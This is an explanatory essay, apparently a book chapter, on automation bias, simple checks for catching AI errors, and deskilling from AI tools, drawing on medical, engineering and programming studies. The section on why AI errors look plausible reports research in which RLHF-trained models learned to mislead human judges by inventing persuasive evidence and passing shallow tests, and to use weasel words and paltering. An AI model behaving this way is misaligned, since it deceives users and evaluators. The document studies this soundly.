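The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers studies of AI systems that explain their advice. Nine of these studies found automation bias and four found none. The four that found none had all tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, and other studies of that kind found much weaker bias. Many of the studies that did find bias had used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers know less about the task, but they also care less about the result and gain by finishing quickly, so the survey can't separate the effect of expertise from that of motivation.

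### When experts do no better

Other results are less favourable to experts. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In Dell'Acqua's hiring experiment, more experienced recruiters did worse than less experienced ones when using the better of the two imperfect tools.

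The format of the advice can matter at least as much as the reader's experience. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Some saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, some a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and others a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time if they saw it alone, about 30% of the time if they saw it with reasoning, and 63% to 80% of the time if they saw it at the top of a list.

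A difference of 30 points or more is larger than the gap between beginners and experts in the mammography experiment. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. Subspecialists working on cases from their own field also did better with the reasoning than with the list, but the researchers did not report whether subspecialists resisted wrong diagnoses better than generalists. The comparison between formats is imperfect because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format, and some radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without it.

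Expertise probably helps most when experts can judge the case themselves. Someone who can see that an artery is normal has a reason to reject the alarm. If the evidence is ambiguous, even an expert may have to guess whether the AI is right, as the recruiters did when they judged mathematical ability from a CV.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Many employers respond to these problems with courses on how AI works and where it fails. One randomized trial, which Sánchez also reviews, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Half received a language model's ordinary suggestions on six written cases. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them.

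The trial can't show that the course was useless, because it had no untrained group. Suppose the errors lowered the trained physicians' accuracy by 10 points. If the same errors would have lowered untrained physicians' accuracy by 20 points, the course halved the damage, but the trial couldn't distinguish this from a course that did nothing. A test of the course would need to give the same errors to trained and untrained physicians, ideally after randomly assigning who takes the course.

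*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 untrained people of similar age and education from nine countries. The comparison group was not random. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

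Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI education may explain the difference. The cadets scored higher on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. They were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing. But neither the index nor the practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the cause remains unclear. The cadets changed their answers less often whether the advice came from an AI or a human, so they may simply have trusted their own judgement more. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

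People's attitudes towards AI predict their errors more consistently than their knowledge of it does. In the emissions experiment, workers with a less favourable view of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. The researchers had measured attitudes for fewer than half of the workers. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. Neither study changed anyone's attitude, so the results do not show that teaching people to distrust AI would make them better checkers.

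People may miss some AI errors because they have difficulty judging advice of any kind. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If the difficulty is that general, a course on AI might not help much.

The evidence is therefore stronger for subject knowledge than for knowledge of AI. It includes a 26-point gap between beginners and experts in mammography and a 40-point gap with the false alarms in the brain scans. No study here isolates how much knowledge of AI reduces errors, though it could still help people decide where to look. Someone who knows that language models invent references has a reason to open the ones they are given, but still needs to understand a source to notice that it does not support the claim.

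### Are real tools wrong this often?

The AI was wrong about half the time in the puzzle experiments, on four of the seven scored tables in the emissions experiment, and on 30% of the test mammograms. Sánchez points out that the mammography error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but such high error rates make the total damage look much greater than it would be with a better tool.

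Suppose the radiologists in the mammography experiment responded to each right or wrong suggestion exactly as they did there, but the AI was wrong only 2% of the time:

| Readers | Rated correctly overall, AI wrong 30% of the time | Rated correctly overall, AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 61.7% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 71.3% | 81.6% |

The advantage of experience shrinks from about ten points to three because experts have far fewer errors to resist. Whether a three-point advantage justifies paying for an expert depends on how a wrong rating would affect the patient.

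People may also rely more on a tool that is rarely wrong. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were modestly higher among people who had seen fewer failures: 27 cents after one, 24 after three and 21 after five. Together with the low-prevalence effect, this greater reliance could mean that workers with a good tool miss a larger share of its errors than people in these experiments did.

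But some tools in use are far from good. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognized how poor it was, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time and couldn't see its overall record.

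Court filings that cite invented cases are the best-known professional failures outside the laboratory. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. Courts have since dealt with many similar filings, but counting them doesn't give an error rate, because the count leaves out inventions that nobody caught, and nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its citations properly. These errors are also easier to detect than those in an ambiguous mammogram, because any lawyer can look up a case in a legal database and find that it does not exist.

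## How does a sniff test catch an error, and which errors get past it?

Looking up a case shows whether it exists, but a sniff test relies only on what the reader already knows. The more precise that knowledge is, the more errors the test can catch.

### Six ways to check one figure

Suppose an AI-written report says that households in a city of one million people use 50 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on most electricity bills, so that is 50,000 kWh per person. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 5.7 kilowatts per person, enough to keep two electric kettles boiling day and night, which is absurd. A reader can catch this error with an order-of-magnitude check, which means checking whether a number is roughly the right size, without looking up any data about the city.

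Now suppose the true figure is 1.8 TWh and the report gives 2.2 TWh. That is about 205 watts per person in truth and 250 in the report. Both sound reasonable, so the error passes, even though it overstates the city's use by 22%.

Suppose the reader has their own estimate, E, and trusts it to within a factor of k. They will accept any figure between E ÷ k and E × k. If the estimate is close to the truth, they will reject only figures that are wrong by more than a factor of about k. With an estimate of 2 TWh and a k of 3, they accept anything from about 0.7 to 6 TWh, so they would reject 50 but accept 2.2. To catch the 2.2, they would have to know the city's use to within about 20%, and a reader who knew that would have little need for the report.

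The check is weaker if the estimate is poor. If the city used only 0.7 TWh, the report could overstate its consumption almost ninefold before the reader objected. A narrower range would catch more errors, but it would also reject more correct figures. A cold city that heats its homes with electricity might use more than 6 TWh.

Checking the units catches some errors that have nothing to do with size. If the report says that households use "200 megawatts a year", the unit is wrong whatever the number, because a megawatt is already a rate of use. Mixing up two units of the same kind changes the size of the figure, so a sniff test catches the error only if the change is larger than the test's margin of error. Writing terawatt-hours for gigawatt-hours makes a figure a thousand times too large, which almost anyone would notice. Confusing pounds with kilograms changes a weight by a factor of only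 2.2, which a check accurate to within a factor of 3 would miss.

A reader can also check the direction of a result. If a report predicts that better insulation will increase the electricity that homes use for heating, somebody has probably subtracted where they should have added. The reader needs to understand what causes what, but doesn't need to know any of the quantities. This check wouldn't catch a forecast that had the right direction but was three times the right size.

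Adding up the parts can expose much smaller errors. Suppose the report gives 2.2 TWh for households, 1.9 for shops and offices, 1.1 for industry and 4.8 for the whole city. The parts add up to 5.2, so at least one figure is wrong, and the reader has caught the 22% error without knowing anything about electricity. This works because the relation between the parts and the total is exact, which makes k almost 1. But the check doesn't show which figure is wrong, and it fails if the AI tool calculated the total from its own mistaken figure, because the parts still add up to the total.

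Extreme cases are most useful for checking formulas and programs. A formula that forecasts the city's electricity use should give today's figure when growth is zero, and a program that averages a list of bills should not crash when the list is empty. A formula can give the right answer at both extremes and still be wrong in between.

Finally, the reader can do as Petrov did with his radars and compare the figure with an independent source, which may take only a minute. The grid operator's figure of 1.8 TWh would expose the error. The source must be independent because, if the AI tool copied its number from a web page, finding the same number there shows only that it copied correctly.

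### Students with a rigged calculator

Most of these checks take seconds, but people often don't make them. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave students an on-screen calculator programmed to give some wrong answers. In the first of three studies, 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette worked through six problems, believing they were trying out a tutoring program. For half of them, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two problems, showing 1994 minus 1942 as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 divided by 12 as 648 instead of about 564.

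The researchers counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the whole calculation or gave the right answer despite what the calculator showed. By that measure, 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction problem were suspicious, as were 8 of the 109 who used it for the division problem. When the researchers invited feedback at the end, only 4 of the 120 students mentioned any suspicion.

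An error of 15% is too small for rough knowledge to expose, but a glance at the last digits gives an exact check on the subtraction. Since 4 minus 2 is 2, the answer has to end in 2, and 60 does not. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it.

They then tried larger errors on 61 people, adding 30%, 60%, 90% or 120%. Only 120% made people substantially more suspicious, so they used it in two further studies at Texas Tech University. The calculator now gave 114 for the subtraction and about 1,240 for the division. It also broke basic rules of arithmetic on two new problems, showing −9 × −7 as a negative number and 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45. The last study offered 12 gift cards worth $5 each as prizes for students drawn at random from the top 15%.

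| Suspicious students, of those who used the calculator | 15% added | 120% added | 120% added, with a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 (wrong sign) | not asked | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 (3 added) | not asked | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

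The students who could win a prize scored higher on the study's maths questions than the students in the earlier studies, so they were probably trying harder. But they were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator across the two problems with inflated answers.

The wording of the problems mattered more. Half the students saw bare sums, and the other half saw the same sums as everyday questions, such as the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. The everyday wording made no significant difference when the calculator added 15%, but it helped a great deal when the calculator added 120%. We would expect this from the factor of k, since a grandmother of 60 is ordinary and one of 114 is not. Across the studies, students who saw bare sums were not significantly more suspicious of the larger error. A large error was easier to notice when the question connected it to something the students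 already knew, which is also why it helps to express terawatt-hours in kettles.

In all three studies, students who scored higher on numeracy used the calculator about as often as the others but were more likely to become suspicious, because their knowledge helped them notice its mistakes.

The counts leave out students who worked out a problem in their heads, and some of those students may have been the best checkers. Calculators are also far more reliable than AI tools, so a student whose mental arithmetic disagrees with the calculator has good reason to suspect the mental arithmetic. People might notice a larger share of errors from a tool they know is fallible.

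The paper misprints 53 of 96 as 52.21% instead of 55%. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) reports that 47% of students accepted the 114-year-old, a figure that seems to come from this misprint. The share calculated from the study's counts is 45%. Nobody could tell from general knowledge that 47% was wrong, but dividing 53 by 96 reveals the mistake.

### The loss of Sleipner A

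Engineers faced a much more expensive version of this problem with Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform. On 23 August 1991, builders were slowly lowering its 110-metre-high concrete base into a Norwegian fjord so that they could float the deck over it. A wall gave way, and the base filled with water and broke up as it sank. According to *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a teaching exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $700 million.

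*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains what went wrong. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, with small triangular gaps between some of them that were open at the top. Seawater filled these gaps and pressed on their walls. The designers' software underestimated the shear at the ends of those walls, meaning the force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. NAFEMS puts the underestimate at about 45%, and an investigation by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organization, put it at 47%.

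An engineer could have calculated the correct force by hand. The water presses evenly along the wall, which is held in place at its two ends, so each end has to carry half the total load. In NAFEMS's simplified example, the load is 5 newtons and each end carries 2.5. A computer model that was 45% too low would give about 1.4. This is another check that the parts add up, because the forces on a wall that is standing still must balance.

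An order-of-magnitude check would have missed the error because the true force was less than twice the computed one. The hand calculation catches the error because it gives an exact figure, half of a known load, but the engineer needs to understand how a wall carries a load to know that the calculation applies.

The engineers made manual checks, but at places the software had selected. It examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads, then listed the critical ones. Because it had underestimated the force on these walls and overestimated their strength, it left them off the list. The engineers therefore made an omission error. A list of critical places can look plausible even when the most important one is missing, and checking only the listed places won't reveal the omission. To notice it, an engineer has to work out which places should be on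 the list before reading it.

Collins and colleagues report that the company's expensive and very formal quality assurance also missed the errors. They add that the designers had specified some of the outer walls as 490 millimetres thick instead of 500, which suggests the designers believed their calculations were very precise.

The hand calculation might not have saved the platform by itself. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the loss to both the inaccurate computer analysis and a poor arrangement of the steel reinforcement. The design rules of the time also overestimated the strength of the concrete. Under those rules, the wall should have withstood the water pressure at a depth of 120 metres, but it failed at about 65. An engineer who calculated the force correctly but trusted the rules might still have approved the wall. A hand calculation can expose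 a mistake in the steps it repeats, but not in an assumption it shares with the software.

Finding and fixing the software's flaws would have taken a long time, and the gas field was losing perhaps $1 million a day, so the engineers designed the replacement by hand, using the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier. They had built most of it by the time the new computer results arrived, and they successfully joined it to its deck in April 1993. Collins and colleagues concluded that engineers should always make simple hand calculations, however sophisticated the software, both to check the results and to understand what matters in the design.

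### Can experts trust their first impressions?

Experienced people often sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is. *The Gist of the Abnormal* (Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues, 2013) tested this with medical images and found that experts could pick out abnormal ones better than chance after a very brief look.

Later research on mammograms supports this. Radiologists in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021) saw each image for half a second or for as long as they liked, and the extra time made no dramatic difference to the quality of their first impressions. Untrained people did no better than chance even with unlimited time, so the impression depends on expertise. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), 23 radiologists viewed older mammograms from women who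 later turned out to have cancer. Other doctors had reported those images as normal, and some showed no visible sign of cancer, but the radiologists' impressions still gave some indication of it.

Experts' first impressions are not very reliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions after half-second looks. On a scale where 1 means a radiologist's two sets of ratings agreed perfectly, only 13 of the 39 reached 0.6, the minimum standard for reliability, and none reached 0.75, the level that counts as good. Agreement between different radiologists was only 0.31. An expert's hunch therefore justifies a closer look, but not a decision to accept or reject something without one.

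Whether a hunch is reliable depends on how the person acquired it. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition worked well. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some have recognized dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers can't meet the first, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

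Someone checking AI output may have excellent intuition about the subject but little sense of how the tool fails. An accountant who has closed the books every month for twenty years has had plenty of feedback on what normal accounts look like, but seldom learns which of the AI summaries they accepted were wrong. A new version of the tool may also make different mistakes from the last one. Intuition about the subject may itself cover only part of it. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors can be skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much less skilled at recognizing signs of fraud.

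People cannot tell by feel which of their intuitions are reliable. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective universities. They argue that confidence is a poor guide because it often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is. This is a particular problem with AI-written text, which usually fits together very well.

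### Why AI errors look plausible

A careless human writer tends to leave signs, such as a misspelled name, a sentence that contradicts the one before, or a total that changes between pages. Experienced readers treat these as warnings about the rest of the work, but fluent AI text seldom contains them.

In a 2026 account from Boston University, a biostatistician describes building an AI pipeline during an internship to extract statistics from published papers. The results looked good at first, but about an hour later a closer look turned up wrong statistics, missing results and mismatched article identifiers that the model's own quality control had missed. The biostatistician writes that such pipelines "fail fluently". Years of work on clinical studies had taught the biostatistician what the statistics should look like, but neither they nor the colleagues they consulted knew enough software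 engineering to review that part of the code, so they could only spot-check its output.

Training may make the problem worse. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, RLHF can reward the model as much for being convincing as for being accurate.

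Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers paid people extra for correct judgements and gave them three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved far more of their mistakes:

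| Wrong outputs that people judged correct | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The wrong answers had lost many of the faults that people look for. Before the training, the model might begin an argument by defending one answer and end it by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented for them was more persuasive. Its faulty programs had typically failed the first test that a participant wrote, but after the training some passed all three to five of a participant's tests. They were also less likely to contain the mistakes that participants looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, which checking an extreme case can reveal. Participants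 spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

The reason is fairly clear for the programs. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, which in effect trained it to pass a sniff test. When they rewarded full correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

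The experiment on story questions has since drawn serious criticism. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and found that the training had cut the stories off after about 480 tokens (short pieces of text), when the average story had about 5,000. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question, so the model could seldom work out the right answer. The system that scored the answers was not given the story either, so the model earned its reward by giving answers that sounded right.

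They repeated one of the two story experiments with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They did not repeat the part with human judges or re-run the programming experiment. They found shortened texts in the programming experiment too, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the effect.

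In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argued that popular training software often shortens texts and that real people with limited time cannot check long documents either. Those are fair reasons to study such a setup, but the original paper had presented it as ordinary practice without mentioning the cuts. The story results are therefore weak evidence about how often normal training makes models more misleading, but better evidence about people, who accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right when it could not work out the correct answer.

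Chandna and his co-authors accept the general point that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some more evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a marketplace test, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The experiment measured the language of the responses, so it does not show how many people would have believed them.

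A tool's errors can become harder to notice even if the tool becomes no more persuasive. Developers find it easiest to remove the errors that are easiest to detect, so a larger share of the remaining errors look right. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in a month's work, and a sniff test catches 80 of them. A new version eliminates 75 of those 80 but only 5 of the other 20. It makes 20 errors, of which the sniff test catches only 5, so 15 get past the reader, down from 20. To catch any of those 15, the reader needs a more precise check, such as confirming that a total adds up or consulting a source that the tool did not use.

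## Does leaving the work to AI wear away the understanding needed to check it?

More precise checks require more knowledge, and Bainbridge argued that people keep such knowledge only by doing the work. If she was right, AI tools could both make experts forget what they know (deskilling) and stop novices from learning it in the first place (never-skilling). So far, there is better evidence that AI can stop people learning.

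### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

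Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which it was switched on for some days and off for others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined the 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

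The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per hundred colonoscopies in both periods. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Advanced adenomas and cancers are both rare enough that the study could have missed a real change in detection.

If using AI did make the doctors worse at working without it, some trials have probably exaggerated its benefits. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the tool was on. That rate was about three percentage points higher than on days without the tool and about three points lower than before it was introduced, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit reported in earlier trials may come from doctors in the comparison group getting worse at working without AI.

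### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after study can show that detection fell, but not that the tool caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, including those with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, which the researchers could not check because they had no record of how long each inspection took. Adjusting for age and sex does not remove unrecorded differences between the two periods.

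The 25.3% detection rate with AI is another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about eight points, which would have raised these doctors' rate from about 28% to about 36%. Even a useless tool should have left it near 28%. The doctors may have become so much worse that the tool could not make up for it, but a change in the patients would explain both low figures.

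Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, by 12.1 percentage points at the centre that started at 39.7% and by 8.4 at the one that started at 29.4%. An unusually high rate over three months is often partly luck, so it tends to fall afterwards even if nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the decline.

They also argue that doctors with so much experience were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. But it would be equally surprising for such experienced doctors to lose a skill so quickly. The researchers propose that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That sounds more like making less effort than forgetting what an adenoma looks like, and it might be easier to reverse.

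A comparison with similar centres that never received the tool would have answered many of these objections, because those centres would have gone through the same winter and the same suspension of screening. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, similarly warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

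### Later studies found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The study measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

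| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Their detection rate of 36.3% afterwards is weak evidence of learning, because three of the seven, who had started with below-average rates, did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The improvement almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors.

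For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A loss nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible, though the best estimate is close to zero.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any deskilling may therefore wear off once doctors stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing measurable from the tool, so they may never have relied on it much.

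A Japanese study makes the explanation about timing less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a hospital that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. The doctors did colonoscopies both with and without AI for three years, much as the Polish doctors had for three months. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved.

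An editorial published with this study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that it covered a single hospital, left out beginners and had developers of the AI system on the research team. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced.) Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) says that the studies of deskilling differ too much in period, population and method to support definite conclusions.

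Taken together, the colonoscopy studies show that experienced doctors might lose some skill while they use AI, but not that they usually do.

### The accountants who lost their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how staff at an accounting firm came to depend on software that handled fixed assets, such as the buildings and machines a business owns for years. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life, so a machine that costs €10,000 and lasts five years might count as an expense of €2,000 a year. The software did this work and produced the reports.

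The firm then dropped the software during a reorganization. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not do the task without it, which caused major problems for clients. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), appears to cover the same case, although it calls the company an IT service firm. It describes the software as seemingly effective and says the deskilling became apparent only when the company stopped using it.

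In the cycle the 2023 paper describes, relying on the software made both the staff and the organization complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own competence, and assessed its output less carefully. Their skills then eroded, and they became more dependent on the software.

Suppose the software had recorded another €2,000 expense for the machine in a sixth year. Anyone who understood the calculation would object that the expenses now added up to more than the machine had cost, but an accountant who had forgotten how the €2,000 was calculated would have no reason to question it.

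Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that a company can safely let its workers lose obsolete skills, but not skills they need because they are still accountable for the task.

We can't judge from this case how common the problem is, because it concerns one company and came to light because something had gone wrong. Some of the staff may also have joined after the software arrived and never learned the task, which would be never-skilling. But the case suggests that the colonoscopy results are so much milder because the doctors still operated the camera and searched the screen themselves, even on days when the tool was on, while the accountants had handed over the whole job.

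### Programmers learning something new

A randomized experiment can test never-skilling within an hour, because the researchers can pick something that no participant knows yet. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All of them had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

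This is the Anthropic trial mentioned earlier, in which the average score was about 50% with AI and 67% without. (The paper's text gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, but reports it as 17%.) The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time.

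The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose faults in code, the skill they would need to check an AI tool's work. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is less certain than the overall result. They suggest that the group without AI learned more from its own mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the group with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them required learning something about it.

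The programmers had little reason to learn Trio. They received a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as possible, and would not need Trio at work the next day. An employee who had to maintain the code might have paid more attention. But newer coding agents do far more of the work than the chat assistant in this experiment, so they may leave programmers even less to learn from.

### What the better learners did

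Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people worked and sorted those with AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
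| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well on the quiz as the group without AI. Those who relied on the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and had the lowest scores.

These are correlations from tiny groups, and the 86% comes from two people. Participants chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better prepared, and those who kept asking for fixes may have done so because they were already confused. Testing whether asking for explanations helps would require telling a random half of the participants to do it.

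One comparison suggests that the effort has to go into the right thing. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it into their file, but did not score noticeably better. Bainbridge warned that keeping a log has the same weakness.

### Code that students did not understand

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 54 computer science students understood code they had just submitted. The students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. No group worked without AI.

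The students with the agent finished faster and built more accurate websites, but they scored much lower than the chatbot users when the researchers asked what was in their code and what it did. All the students then added features to their own game with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better, but they had started with more complete code. When the researchers adjusted for that, the chatbot users did better.

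A teacher or manager who looked only at the finished websites could not have told which of the students using agents were able to check them. These students built good sites regardless of how much they knew about web programming beforehand, but those who knew less also understood less of their own code. Among chatbot users, those who knew more beforehand built better sites.

The agent showed students each proposed change and summarized what it had done, which should have helped them keep up. The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who let changes through automatically by sending the next request averaged 62%. But the first group also knew more to begin with, and even they scored below the average chatbot user. Reading the agent's changes did not seem to teach students as much as writing the code.

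### Puzzles with a hint button

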